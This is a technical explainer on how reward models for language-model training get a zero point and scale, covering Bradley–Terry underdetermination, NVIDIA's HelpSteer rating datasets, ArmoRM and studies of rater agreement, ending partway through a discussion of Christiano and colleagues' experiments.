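# Anchoring reward model scores with absolute ratings, centering penalties and reference responses

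## What pairwise comparisons leave undetermined

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response to it and outputs one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people would judge better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write responses that receive a high reward. They can also sample several responses to one question and return only the highest-scoring one, or score a large body of text and keep the highest-scoring part as training data.

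Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. A comparison doesn't show whether both responses were excellent or both were useless, so a score learned only from comparisons lacks a zero. In a subtler way, it also lacks a unit. An anchor is anything a developer adds to training or scoring to supply a zero or a unit. Human ratings, penalties that pull rewards toward zero and fixed reference responses are all anchors, but they differ considerably in what they supply.

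### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model is the standard link between scores and choices. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Every item i has a positive strength πᵢ, and item i beats item j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). With λᵢ = log πᵢ, this probability equals σ(λᵢ − λⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. The gap λᵢ − λⱼ is the logarithm of the odds that i beats j, measured in logits. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

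Reward modeling puts r(x, y), the network's output for response y to prompt x, in the place of λ. Training then looks for the network that makes the annotators' actual choices most probable, which means minimizing

L(r) = −Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where the sum runs over all labeled pairs, y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l the one the annotator turned down. This is logistic regression on differences between rewards.

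Pairwise comparisons between responses to the same prompt can show which response is better and by how much, but not whether either is good. Suppose an ideal judge, rating on a scale from 0 to 4, would give the two responses to prompt A a 4 and a 3, and the two responses to prompt B a 1 and a 0. If one rating point equals one logit, 73% of annotators will prefer the better response to each prompt. Even unlimited comparisons would yield only these two identical rates, which can't show that A's worse response is good while B's better response is poor.

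### Prompt offsets and the global constant

The algebra takes one line. Let C(x) be any quantity that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to every reward for that prompt:

[ r(x, y₁) + C(x) ] − [ r(x, y₂) + C(x) ] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The loss contains only such differences, so r + C fits every possible comparison exactly as well as r does. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley–Terry model underdetermined for this reason. C(x) is the prompt offset. Here are the deserved ratings next to two reward models that fit the data equally well:

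| Response | Deserved rating | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A2 | 3 | −0.5 | −2 |
| B1 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| B2 | 0 | −0.5 | 5 |

In every column, the two responses to each prompt differ by one logit, so every column predicts that the higher-scored response will be preferred 73% of the time. Yet reward model 2 scores the useless B2 six points above the excellent A1. More comparisons within the two prompts would provide no evidence against these scores.

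Chess ratings have a milder version of the problem. Players form one pool, and chains of common opponents connect players who have never met, so the only remaining freedom is to add the same constant to every λ, which changes no predicted result. Public leaderboards of language models work the same way. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes votes from Compar:IA, a French site where people choose between the answers of two models. The fitted ratings are identified only up to an additive constant, meaning that unlimited votes would determine everything about them except that constant, so the paper shifts them all to sum to zero.

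The problem is usually worse for reward models, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Each prompt then has its own free constant, so a dataset of ten thousand prompts leaves ten thousand constants undetermined. If annotators also compared A2 with B1, across the two prompts, and 88% preferred A2, that would fix the level of prompt A relative to prompt B. Only the global constant would remain free, so rewards of 4, 3, 1 and 0 would fit exactly as well as rewards of 0, −1, −3 and −4.

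### The unit

Pairwise comparisons also leave undetermined how large a difference in quality one point of reward represents. The probability that people prefer one response to another depends on both the gap in quality and the amount of noise in their choices, so the Bradley–Terry model's fixed 73% for a reward gap of 1 doesn't determine the difference in quality. A more general model writes the probability as σ((q₁ − q₂)/s), where q is quality and s is the noise scale. Doubling s and every q leaves every probability unchanged. Bradley–Terry sets s to 1. The appendix of *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a broader probabilistic one by explicitly assuming s = 1.

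Suppose a second team of annotators works faster and less carefully, so that s = 2. The better of A1 and A2, which are still one point apart, now wins only σ(0.5), or 62%, of the votes, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.5 although the responses are the same. Reward gaps are therefore in units of annotator noise. An actual project would have to check the assumption that one rating point equals one logit. Models that learn a Gaussian variance for each response drop the fixed noise level, but then something else has to set the scale.

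Changing the shape of the curve makes less difference. The Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal distribution while Bradley–Terry uses the logistic, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the two usually give very similar fits.

The gaps are measurable only because annotators disagree. If every annotator preferred A1 to A2, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew, and no finite gap would be the best fit. The general condition for finite strengths, given by Hamilton and colleagues, is that however the items are split into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves the matching theorems for reward learning. With unlimited data, comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise reveal how far apart two outcomes are, while noiseless comparisons reveal only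 their order. Recovering the distance depends heavily on the noise having exactly that form and on seeing each pair many times.

In theory, pairwise comparisons can identify the gaps between scores as well as their order, but ordinary preference data fall well short of this. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice gives the direction of a preference but not its strength, so standard training has to infer strength from how the network generalizes across comparisons. In practice, the estimated gaps are therefore much less reliable than the order.

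### The offset that a trained network outputs anyway

A trained network still returns some number for A1, so it settles on some offset. If a share p of annotators prefers y₁, and Δ is the reward gap r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), then the slope of the expected loss is σ(Δ) − p with respect to the reward of y₁ and p − σ(Δ) with respect to the reward of y₂. These slopes are equal and opposite, so training moves the two rewards apart or together but does not directly change their sum.

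If the rewards were independent parameters, training on comparisons would leave their sum unchanged. In a network, all rewards depend on the same weights, so an update that widens the gap for one prompt also shifts the rewards for other prompts. The final offset depends on the initial weights and on how the network generalizes.

Pairwise comparisons don't fix a reward model's average score for each prompt, but that average is partly predictable from the prompt. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) used three reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to score responses to 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five language models, averaged the rewards, and fitted a linear model to predict the average from a numerical representation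 of the prompt alone. For one reward model, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance on held-out prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses.

The researchers stress that the loss does not guarantee predictable averages, since an arbitrary C(x) could have made them unpredictable even in principle. They suggest, as speculation, that a single scale may be easiest to learn when a network sees many prompts with only a few responses each, and that refusals may get low rewards whatever the prompt.

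A reward model's average score for a prompt can be predictable without being correct. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a public set of responses with human ratings, that share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six released reward models but about zero for the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer set, the human share was 0.26, and the models' average score for a prompt's responses correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58.

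The level a network assigns to a prompt thus contains some information about quality, mixed with a lot of variation that human ratings do not support. Three of the six models were trained on ratings, not comparisons, so pairwise training cannot be the only cause of this variation.

### Which uses need an anchor

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* also gives a general test. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well give the same result in the intended use.

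Adding the same offset to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response scores highest. It also doesn't affect the usual way of grading reward models, which counts how often they rank two responses to one prompt as people did. A reward model can therefore top such a benchmark with any offsets.

RLHF passes too, at least in its standard mathematical form. There the aim is to maximize the average reward minus a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the optimum:

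π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ).

Replacing r by r + C(x) multiplies the numerator by exp(C(x)/β). It multiplies every term of Z(x) by the same factor, which therefore comes out of the sum and cancels:

π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) exp( C(x)/β ) / [ exp( C(x)/β ) Z(x) ] = π(y | x).

If the starting model writes A1 and A2 equally often and nothing else, and β is 1, the optimal model writes A1 73% of the time under every column of the table above. The unit of reward does affect the result, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β and raises the 73% to 88%. This does little harm as long as developers choose β by experiment; Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. The cancellation applies to the optimal model but not to the training that leads to it. Rafailov and colleagues note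 that earlier RLHF work shifted rewards to an average of zero to reduce their variance during training.

Pairwise comparisons only partly determine choices under risk. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a system that has to choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Adding a constant to all rewards under a single prompt, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change which action is the better choice. But the choice depends on the relative size of the gaps between rewards, and so on how well the assumed noise curve fits.

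A threshold such as "keep every response with a reward above 2" fails the test. It keeps A1 and A2 under the deserved ratings, nothing under reward model 1, and only the two bad responses under reward model 2. Any selection that pools responses to different prompts has this problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cutoff for each of six released reward models so that 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer passed. In the other half, between 26% and 35% passed, which is tolerable. On HelpSteer2, the same cutoffs let through 46% to 60% of responses for five of the six models. The two datasets differ in where their responses came from and who rated them, so part of the jump may reflect real differences in quality, but someone relying on the cutoffs could not have told how much.

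For the same reason, a constraint that keeps the average harmfulness score below some limit is meaningless unless the score has a well-defined zero. Taking the lowest reward from an ensemble of models also fails, since the models may have different offsets.

### Convention and measurement

Either a convention or a measurement can remove a free quantity. A convention uses a rule to pick one of the many reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well, without the new information about quality that a measurement provides. Confusing the two causes much of the trouble with absolute scores.

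Shifting leaderboard ratings to sum to zero is a convention, and so is centering the rewards for each prompt, which turns the example's rewards into 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts. Direct Preference Optimization also fixes the prompt offsets by convention, though less obviously. It skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly, with β log(π/π_ref) acting as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all reward functions that differ only by prompt offsets, exactly one has this form. With β = 1 and a starting model that writes both responses equally often, A1 gets a reward of 0.38 and A2 gets −0.62. B1 and B2 get the same two rewards, so although the scores are now uniquely determined, prompt A still looks no better than prompt B.

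Ratings of 4 for A1 and 1 for B1 would be measurements that fix both offsets, and therefore the global constant. A loss that penalizes the squared distance between reward and rating increases when either offset moves the rewards away from the ratings. A rating of 3 for A2 would also test the unit by showing whether the 73% preference corresponds to a difference of one rating point. All of this depends on how reliable the ratings are.

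The kind of anchor a project needs depends on how it uses the scores. A convention can give the models in an ensemble the shared zero they need, but a filter meant to pass good responses and block bad ones needs a zero based on measured response quality.

It is easy to compare reward scores across datasets by mistake. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned an open base model into an assistant. Before the final RLHF stage, the team scored three public preference datasets with an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The preferred and rejected responses averaged 17.06 and 12.08 in Arena Human Preference, 9.60 and 2.95 in HelpSteer3, and −4.23 and −8.41 in HH-RLHF. Chang and colleagues warn that these averages should be compared only within a dataset, because Bradley–Terry scores share no zero across datasets. The higher average of the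 rejected responses in Arena Human Preference therefore doesn't show that they are better than the preferred responses in HelpSteer3.

Their training setup still uses that zero. A length penalty lowers the reward of an over-long response only when the raw reward is positive. The training algorithm, GRPO, judges each response against others sampled for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all their rewards would normally have no effect. Here it can, because the constant can change whether the penalty applies. The stage worked by the team's own measure, raising the win rate on the hard prompts of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark from 83.1% to 89.1%. Still, over-long versions of A1 and A2 would be penalized if their rewards were 4 and 3 but not if they were −1 and −2, and the comparisons give no reason to prefer either pair of numbers.

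## SteerLM and HelpSteer: regression on human attribute ratings

The most direct way to give reward scores a zero and a unit is to have people rate each response on a fixed scale and train a network to predict the ratings. NVIDIA published a series of datasets and reward models using this approach in 2023 and 2024. The work began with SteerLM, a training method that required scores to be comparable across prompts.

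### Scores as instructions

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed an alternative to RLHF in which the language model's input includes both the prompt and a list of the qualities its response should have. The team started with Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which volunteers had scored each response from 0 to 1 on 13 attributes. They kept seven of these, including quality, helpfulness, humor and toxicity, and converted the scores to whole numbers from 0 to 9. They then trained one network, the attribute prediction model, to predict the scores from a prompt and response and output them as text, for instance "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". They used it to rescore the Open Assistant conversations and to score 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons without ratings. Finally, they trained another network to generate each response from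 the prompt and the predicted scores. To get a good answer, a user asks this network for quality 9 and helpfulness 9.

This works only if a 9 means roughly the same thing for every prompt. Suppose the labels came from reward model 2 in the earlier table, which gave the excellent A1 a score of −1 and the useless B2 a score of 5. A language model trained on those labels would learn to associate high scores with useless answers to some prompts and low scores with excellent answers to others.

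Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 score each model's answers to 80 questions and expressed the total as a percentage of ChatGPT-3.5's. Fine-tuning without attribute labels reached 79.7%, and adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%. A further round of training on the best-rated responses brought it to 98.1%, and replacing the human labels with predicted ones brought it to 102.7%. The researchers attribute the last gain to the predictor smoothing out noise and differences in strictness between annotators. They acknowledge that some of SteerLM's lead over other models may reflect length, since its answers were long and GPT-4 tends to favor long answers.

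SteerLM's predictor learned a probability for each digit, and the most probable digit became the label. If 40% of similar responses had a quality score of 9, 30% had a 5 and 30% had a 4, the label would be 9, although the average score is 6.3. A month later, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) replaced this step with a regression head, a linear output layer that returns a number for each attribute, and reported that it worked better.

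### Five ratings per response

The HelpSteer dataset came with the regression head. NVIDIA collected 10,459 prompts and had one of its own models, with 43 billion parameters, write four responses to each. About 200 annotators in the United States rated the responses, after a training course and a test on 35 samples. They gave each response five whole-number ratings from 0 to 4:

- helpfulness, the overall usefulness of the response
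- correctness, which also covers completeness
- coherence, meaning clarity and consistency
- complexity, from simple to expert language
- verbosity, from terse to wordy

For complexity and verbosity, a higher number isn't necessarily better. After quality checks, 37,120 rated responses remained.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) kept HelpSteer's five attributes and rating scale but collected the data differently. It used two responses per prompt instead of four, drawn from several generations of NVIDIA models, the open model Mixtral and human writers. At least three annotators rated each response, instead of one. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated the response, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed best. It then dropped prompts where the gap still exceeded 2 points, about 10% of the total. In all, the vendor and the researchers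 discarded about half of the annotations. The final set has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts, rated by about 1,000 annotators.

Each rating has a written definition. For helpfulness, a 4 means the response fully meets the spirit of the request, a 2 means it partly helps but misses the overall goal, and a 0 means it is of no use. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, rather than separately as in HelpSteer, so that a much better response would get a much higher rating.

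The reward model is a language model with one extra linear layer. The layer converts the network's internal representation of the end-of-response token into five numbers, and training minimizes the squared error between these numbers and the five human ratings. NVIDIA trained two versions, one from Meta's Llama 3 70B and a larger one, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, from its own Nemotron-4 340B base model.

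On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, the two models scored 88.8% and 92.0%, and the larger one topped the leaderboard in June 2024. When trained on the first HelpSteer instead, the Llama model scored only 66.1%, so the regression method alone doesn't explain the high scores. The newer dataset's more careful labels probably helped, and its prompts, which were closer to ordinary chat, may have helped too.

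RewardBench compares only responses to the same prompt, so it can't show whether the ratings supplied a usable zero. Wang and colleagues claim a usable zero as one advantage of HelpSteer2's reward models. They write that a Bradley–Terry reward of 4 for one prompt need not indicate a better response than a reward of 2 for another, but that a regression reward of 4 does.

### What squared error identifies

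In theory the claim is right. Take one response y to prompt x, and let a be the rating that a randomly chosen annotator gives it, with mean m(x, y) and variance v(x, y). If the network outputs the score r, the expected squared error is

E[ (r − a)² ] = ( r − m(x, y) )² + v(x, y).

The variance doesn't depend on r, so the loss is lowest when r equals the mean rating. With unlimited ratings of every response, exactly one reward function minimizes the loss. Three changes to it show what the ratings fix:

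- Adding a prompt offset C(x) raises the expected loss for that prompt by C(x)².
- Adding a global constant c to every score raises the loss by c².
- Multiplying every score by k raises the loss for each response by (k − 1)² m(x, y)².

Adding a prompt offset or a global constant to the scores does not change the pairwise loss. The slope of the squared error with respect to a response's score r is 2(r − a), where a is the human rating, regardless of the other response's score. Training on squared error can therefore move both scores for a prompt up or down together. A pairwise loss cannot push both scores in the same direction, because its slopes with respect to the two scores always sum to zero.

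In the running example, regression returns the deserved ratings, 4, 3, 1 and 0, with zero error. A filter that keeps every response with a reward above 2 then keeps A1 and A2, as it should. Reward model 1, which gave 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts, has a mean squared error of 6.25, and reward model 2 has one of 25. The best single constant to add to reward model 1's scores is 2, which cuts its error to 2.25. Only separate offsets for prompts A and B can remove the rest.

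The unit is now one point on the annotators' scale instead of one logit. Ratings alone don't measure how often people would prefer A1 to A2, so testing whether one rating point equals one logit requires comparisons.

Most of this anchor comes from measurement. Annotators report whether the responses to prompt A deserve higher scores than those to prompt B, which is a fact about the responses. The numbers attached to the written definitions are a convention. NVIDIA could have numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and lost nothing, because the same numbering applies to every prompt.

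Ratings are only guaranteed to identify the correct score level for each prompt when data is unlimited, and a trained network can be far off. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models, three of which had learned from ratings, and the scores of those three still differed between HelpSteer2 prompts in ways that the human ratings did not. Regression penalizes a false offset on the training prompts, but the network has to predict the level of a new prompt from other prompts, and that prediction can be wrong.

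### From five attributes to one reward

RLHF needs a single number, so somebody has to decide how much each attribute counts. In the HelpSteer2 work, the researchers did. They used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence,

and gave complexity and verbosity no weight. They chose these weights because they best separated preferred from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. This makes RewardBench a poor independent test of the combined score.

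When two responses have similar ratings, the choice of weights can determine which one scores higher. For example, one fully coherent response might be rated 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness, and another 4 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness. Equal weights give a tie, while NVIDIA's weights give the more correct response a higher score, 6.95 to 6.8. Such trade-offs are uncommon in HelpSteer2 because its helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94.

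A weighted sum with the same weights for every prompt preserves the zero point of the ratings. The combined score runs from 0 for a response rated 0 on all three attributes to 7.6 for one rated 4 on all three. Before using it in reinforcement learning, the team subtracted the mean score of the HelpSteer2 responses and divided by the standard deviation. A positive reward then means that a response scored above the HelpSteer2 average, whichever prompt it answers.

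Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, learn the weights from comparisons. Their model, ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), predicts 19 kinds of rating drawn from eight datasets. They argue that turning ratings into comparisons discards information, since a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. They started with an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, which several of them had helped to train with the Bradley–Terry loss. They froze it and fitted only a linear layer on top by squared error, which can be done on a CPU.

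Most of the 19 predicted ratings rose with verbosity. The team therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, choosing the multiple so that no correlation with verbosity remained on a reference dataset. A small additional network, the gating network, then reads the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. Safety can thus count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a math problem. The gating network learns from ten preference datasets by minimizing

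−log σ( β (R_chosen − R_rejected) ),

where R is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings and β is a scale factor that training also adjusts.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it started from and 89.3 for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which is more than 40 times larger. These scores include an older group of test sets, which lowers Nemotron's score from 92.0. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the learned weights.

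Learned weights also weaken the anchor. Suppose annotators rate B1 at 1 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence, and B2 at 0 and 3. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on coherence, the combined scores are 4 − 3w and 3 − 3w. The gap is 1 for every w, so comparisons between B1 and B2 can't determine w. At w = 1 the scores are 1 and 0, and at w = 0 they are 4 and 3, which would make prompt B's responses look as good as prompt A's. The weights can therefore reintroduce a prompt offset, though the combined scores stay within the range of the ratings. In ArmoRM a single gating network serves all prompts, and most pairs differ by unequal amounts on different attributes, so the data constrain the weights more than in this example. Still, the pairwise loss depends only on gaps, so training doesn't check whether the weights produce the right absolute level.

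The factor β sets the number of logits per unit of combined rating, and the team started it at 100. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, found typical gaps between two responses of 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM's scores, against 4 to 10 for Skywork-Reward, a model with a single reward output. If β stayed near 100, ArmoRM's gaps would amount to 2 to 10 logits, so the hundredfold difference could come mostly from the different units.

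Later researchers often set the attribute weights themselves. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) selects pairs of ArmoRM's 19 outputs and trains language models on an equally weighted mixture of each pair. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 ratings to define many different targets and tests how well a model can adapt to each. Both papers treat the weighting as a choice about values, which can't be settled by predicting the ratings accurately.

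### Where the rating scale breaks down

Squared error treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, but Wang and colleagues describe the HelpSteer2 ratings as ordinal, meaning that only their order is certain. The spacing between levels matters when ratings of the same response vary. Suppose half of the annotators give response P a 4 and half give it a 1, while everyone gives response Q a 2. P has the higher mean, 2.5 to 2. If level 2 is worth 3 points and levels 0, 1 and 4 are unchanged, Q has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5. The order of the levels is the same in both cases, so annotators who follow the written definitions would give identical ratings.

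The scale also has a ceiling of 4. The average coherence rating rose from 3.30 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, as stronger models wrote the responses, and Wang and colleagues conclude that coherence is no longer a challenge for such models. An attribute on which nearly every response gets a 4 hardly helps to tell responses apart. The same would happen to helpfulness if annotators applied the old definitions to much better models. In the running example, A1 gets a mean of 4 only if every annotator gives it a 4. If one in four gives it a 3, the mean falls to 3.75, since no annotator can offset the 3 with a 5. A better response would also get at most a 4, although people comparing it with A1 could easily prefer it.

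Even below the ceiling, a five-point scale produces many ties. When the team converted the HelpSteer2 training ratings into preference pairs, it discarded every pair with equal helpfulness scores. This left 7,221 of about 10,150 pairs, so roughly 29% were ties.

Finally, the mean rating doesn't show how much raters disagreed. A response that everyone rates 2 has the same target as one that half rate 4 and half rate 0. This was a problem for SteerLM 2.0, a later version of NVIDIA's training method, because it needed a probability for each rating level and the reward model supplied only a mean. NVIDIA estimated the probabilities with a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve on a bounded range, and used the same concentration for every response. For a predicted rating of 2, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, regardless of how much raters disagreed.

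The filtering also changes what the regression estimates, because the network learns the mean of only the ratings that are kept. Suppose five annotators rate a response 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0, for a mean of 2.4. The three ratings that agree best are 4, 4 and 3, which pass the 2-point limit and average 3.67. This is an improvement if the discarded ratings were careless, but if people really differ about what makes a good answer, the score represents only the largest cluster of opinion.

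### HelpSteer3 and the return to comparisons

For its next large release, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA collected no such ratings. Annotators compared two responses and chose one of six levels from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better). They could also mark both responses as invalid, which is an absolute judgment, but the team removed every pair marked this way. NVIDIA had already collected preference labels of this kind for the HelpSteer2 responses in 2024.

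| Dataset | What annotators labeled | Annotators | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (2023) | 37,120 responses | about 200 | five ratings, 0 to 4 |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 21,362 responses | about 1,000 | five ratings, 0 to 4 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | over 6,400 | one preference, −3 to 3 |

The team argues for the new dataset and the training loss without criticizing absolute ratings. The main argument for the dataset is diversity. Earlier public datasets covered mostly simple English prompts, so the team added science, programming and 13 natural languages other than English, and recruited specialists with relevant degrees, work experience or language skills. The team chose a "scaled" Bradley–Terry loss, which gives more weight to pairs with a stronger stated preference, because it had beaten both the plain version and one with a margin in the team's earlier work.

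Stated strengths also raise a scale problem, because the labels cluster near −2 and 2 for general, science and programming prompts but near 0 for multilingual prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two annotation companies may have encouraged different labeling habits, or that the multilingual prompts were easier.

The new reward models can again add an arbitrary constant to all their scores for a given prompt, but this does little harm in the team's own use. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B with a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Training with the best of the reward models raised Llama's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 62.4 to 87.0.

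The team also reported 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two benchmarks that likewise test the order of responses. It declared RewardBench obsolete because some of its questions contain clues to the right answer and the best models scored above 95%, so Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's 92.0% is now only of historical interest. The team's strongest models in 2025 write a critique of a response before scoring it. Averaging 32 such scores gave 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench. Even a single critique takes over 100 times the computation of an ordinary reward model.

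Researchers now use the older rating-based work mainly as a source of baselines, attributes and data for other studies. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses SteerLM's method of listing attributes and levels in the prompt as a baseline for controlling language models. *ORBIT* (2026) tests ways of adjusting a model's behavior without retraining it and uses the HelpSteer attributes as goals. MSRS, one of the methods it compares, selects HelpSteer responses with helpfulness above 2, coherence above 3 and verbosity below 2. These cutoffs apply across responses to thousands of different prompts. The HelpSteer3 preference labels would not allow this, because they compare responses to the same prompt.

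## How reliable and how costly absolute ratings are

A reward model trained on absolute ratings gets its zero and its unit from the raters, so the anchor is only as good as their ratings. Many researchers collect comparisons instead because they expect people to compare more consistently than they score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives this as the main reason for asking people which of two video clips showed better behavior. Studies that measured agreement mostly found a small difference between the two methods. Some also found that raters who largely agree on the order of responses can use very different parts of the scale, which matters more for an anchor.

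### Agreement between raters

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected absolute ratings and pairwise preferences for the same translations. They chose 400 pairs of German-to-English machine translations in which the two translations had similar lengths but different quality. Sixteen university students scored the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen students saw the pairs and picked the better translation or marked "no preference". A quarter of the pairs appeared twice, to measure how well each person agreed with their own earlier judgment.

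The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Agreement between raters was similarly low in both formats, at 0.231 for ratings and 0.239 for comparisons. The team then standardized the ratings by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, which raised their α to 0.282. This was significantly higher than the α for raw ratings, but not significantly different from the α for comparisons. Individual raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51 against 0.40), though with so few people this could be chance.

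Dropping inconsistent raters helped more than changing the format. α for standardized ratings rose to 0.51 with only the eight most self-consistent raters, and α for comparisons reached 0.39 with only the five most self-consistent comparers. The team picked these cutoffs after seeing the data, so the same gains may not appear in a new project. Two years later, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) noted that researchers were promoting pairwise preferences for summarization and language modeling without evaluating how reliable those preferences were.

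Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, repeated the test with professional translators and three formats. In the first, annotators read a single translation and marked each error with a category and a severity, which together give a score. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, the simplest, they only said which of two translations was better, and whether it was much better.

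| Krippendorff's α | Scored one at a time | Scored side by side | Chose between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, German to English | 0.28 | not tested | 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Song and colleagues, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

All the scores in the table are standardized per rater. Song and colleagues converted them to "better", "worse" or "tied" before measuring agreement, so the rows should not be compared with each other.

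Agreement was highest when annotators gave absolute scores with both translations in view. For Chinese to English, when the two translations contained the same error, annotators marked it identically 67% of the time if they saw the translations side by side and 24% of the time if they saw them separately. For English to German, the figures were 78% and 40%. Much of the usual advantage of comparisons may therefore come from seeing an alternative, and raters giving absolute scores can also be shown one. HelpSteer2 used a similar setup, in which annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other.

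Comparisons did better in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where annotators judged aesthetic quality. The correlation between one annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. Annotators thus agreed fairly well on rankings in both formats, but they used the rating scale differently. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Rank correlation ignores differences in level, so high agreement on rankings is weak evidence that ratings make a good anchor.

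### Which labels train the better reward model

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one network on the standardized ratings with squared error and another on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. They tested how well each network's scores ranked 1,314 new translations by how little editing each would need to match a human reference. The rank correlation was 0.22 for the rating-trained network and 0.13 for the comparison-trained one. Both correlations are weak, which the team attributes to overfitting on so few labels. They also used each network as the reward for training a translation system. This raised the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

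The ratings' advantage more likely came from anchoring than from rater reliability. When the team trained both networks on simulated labels, computed from an automatic metric with no human noise, the gap was at least as large, at 0.26 against 0.13. The test put all 1,314 translations, presumably of many different sentences, into one ranking, while a network trained on comparisons has a free offset for every source sentence. Ratings fix those offsets, so they should have an advantage on such a test even if people compare just as reliably as they rate.

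Christiano and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training signal, but both came from a program rather than human raters, so neither contained errors. Their agents learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games using a reward model trained on comparisons between clips one or two seconds long. In one experiment, the researchers instead trained the reward model by squared error to predict each clip's true total reward.

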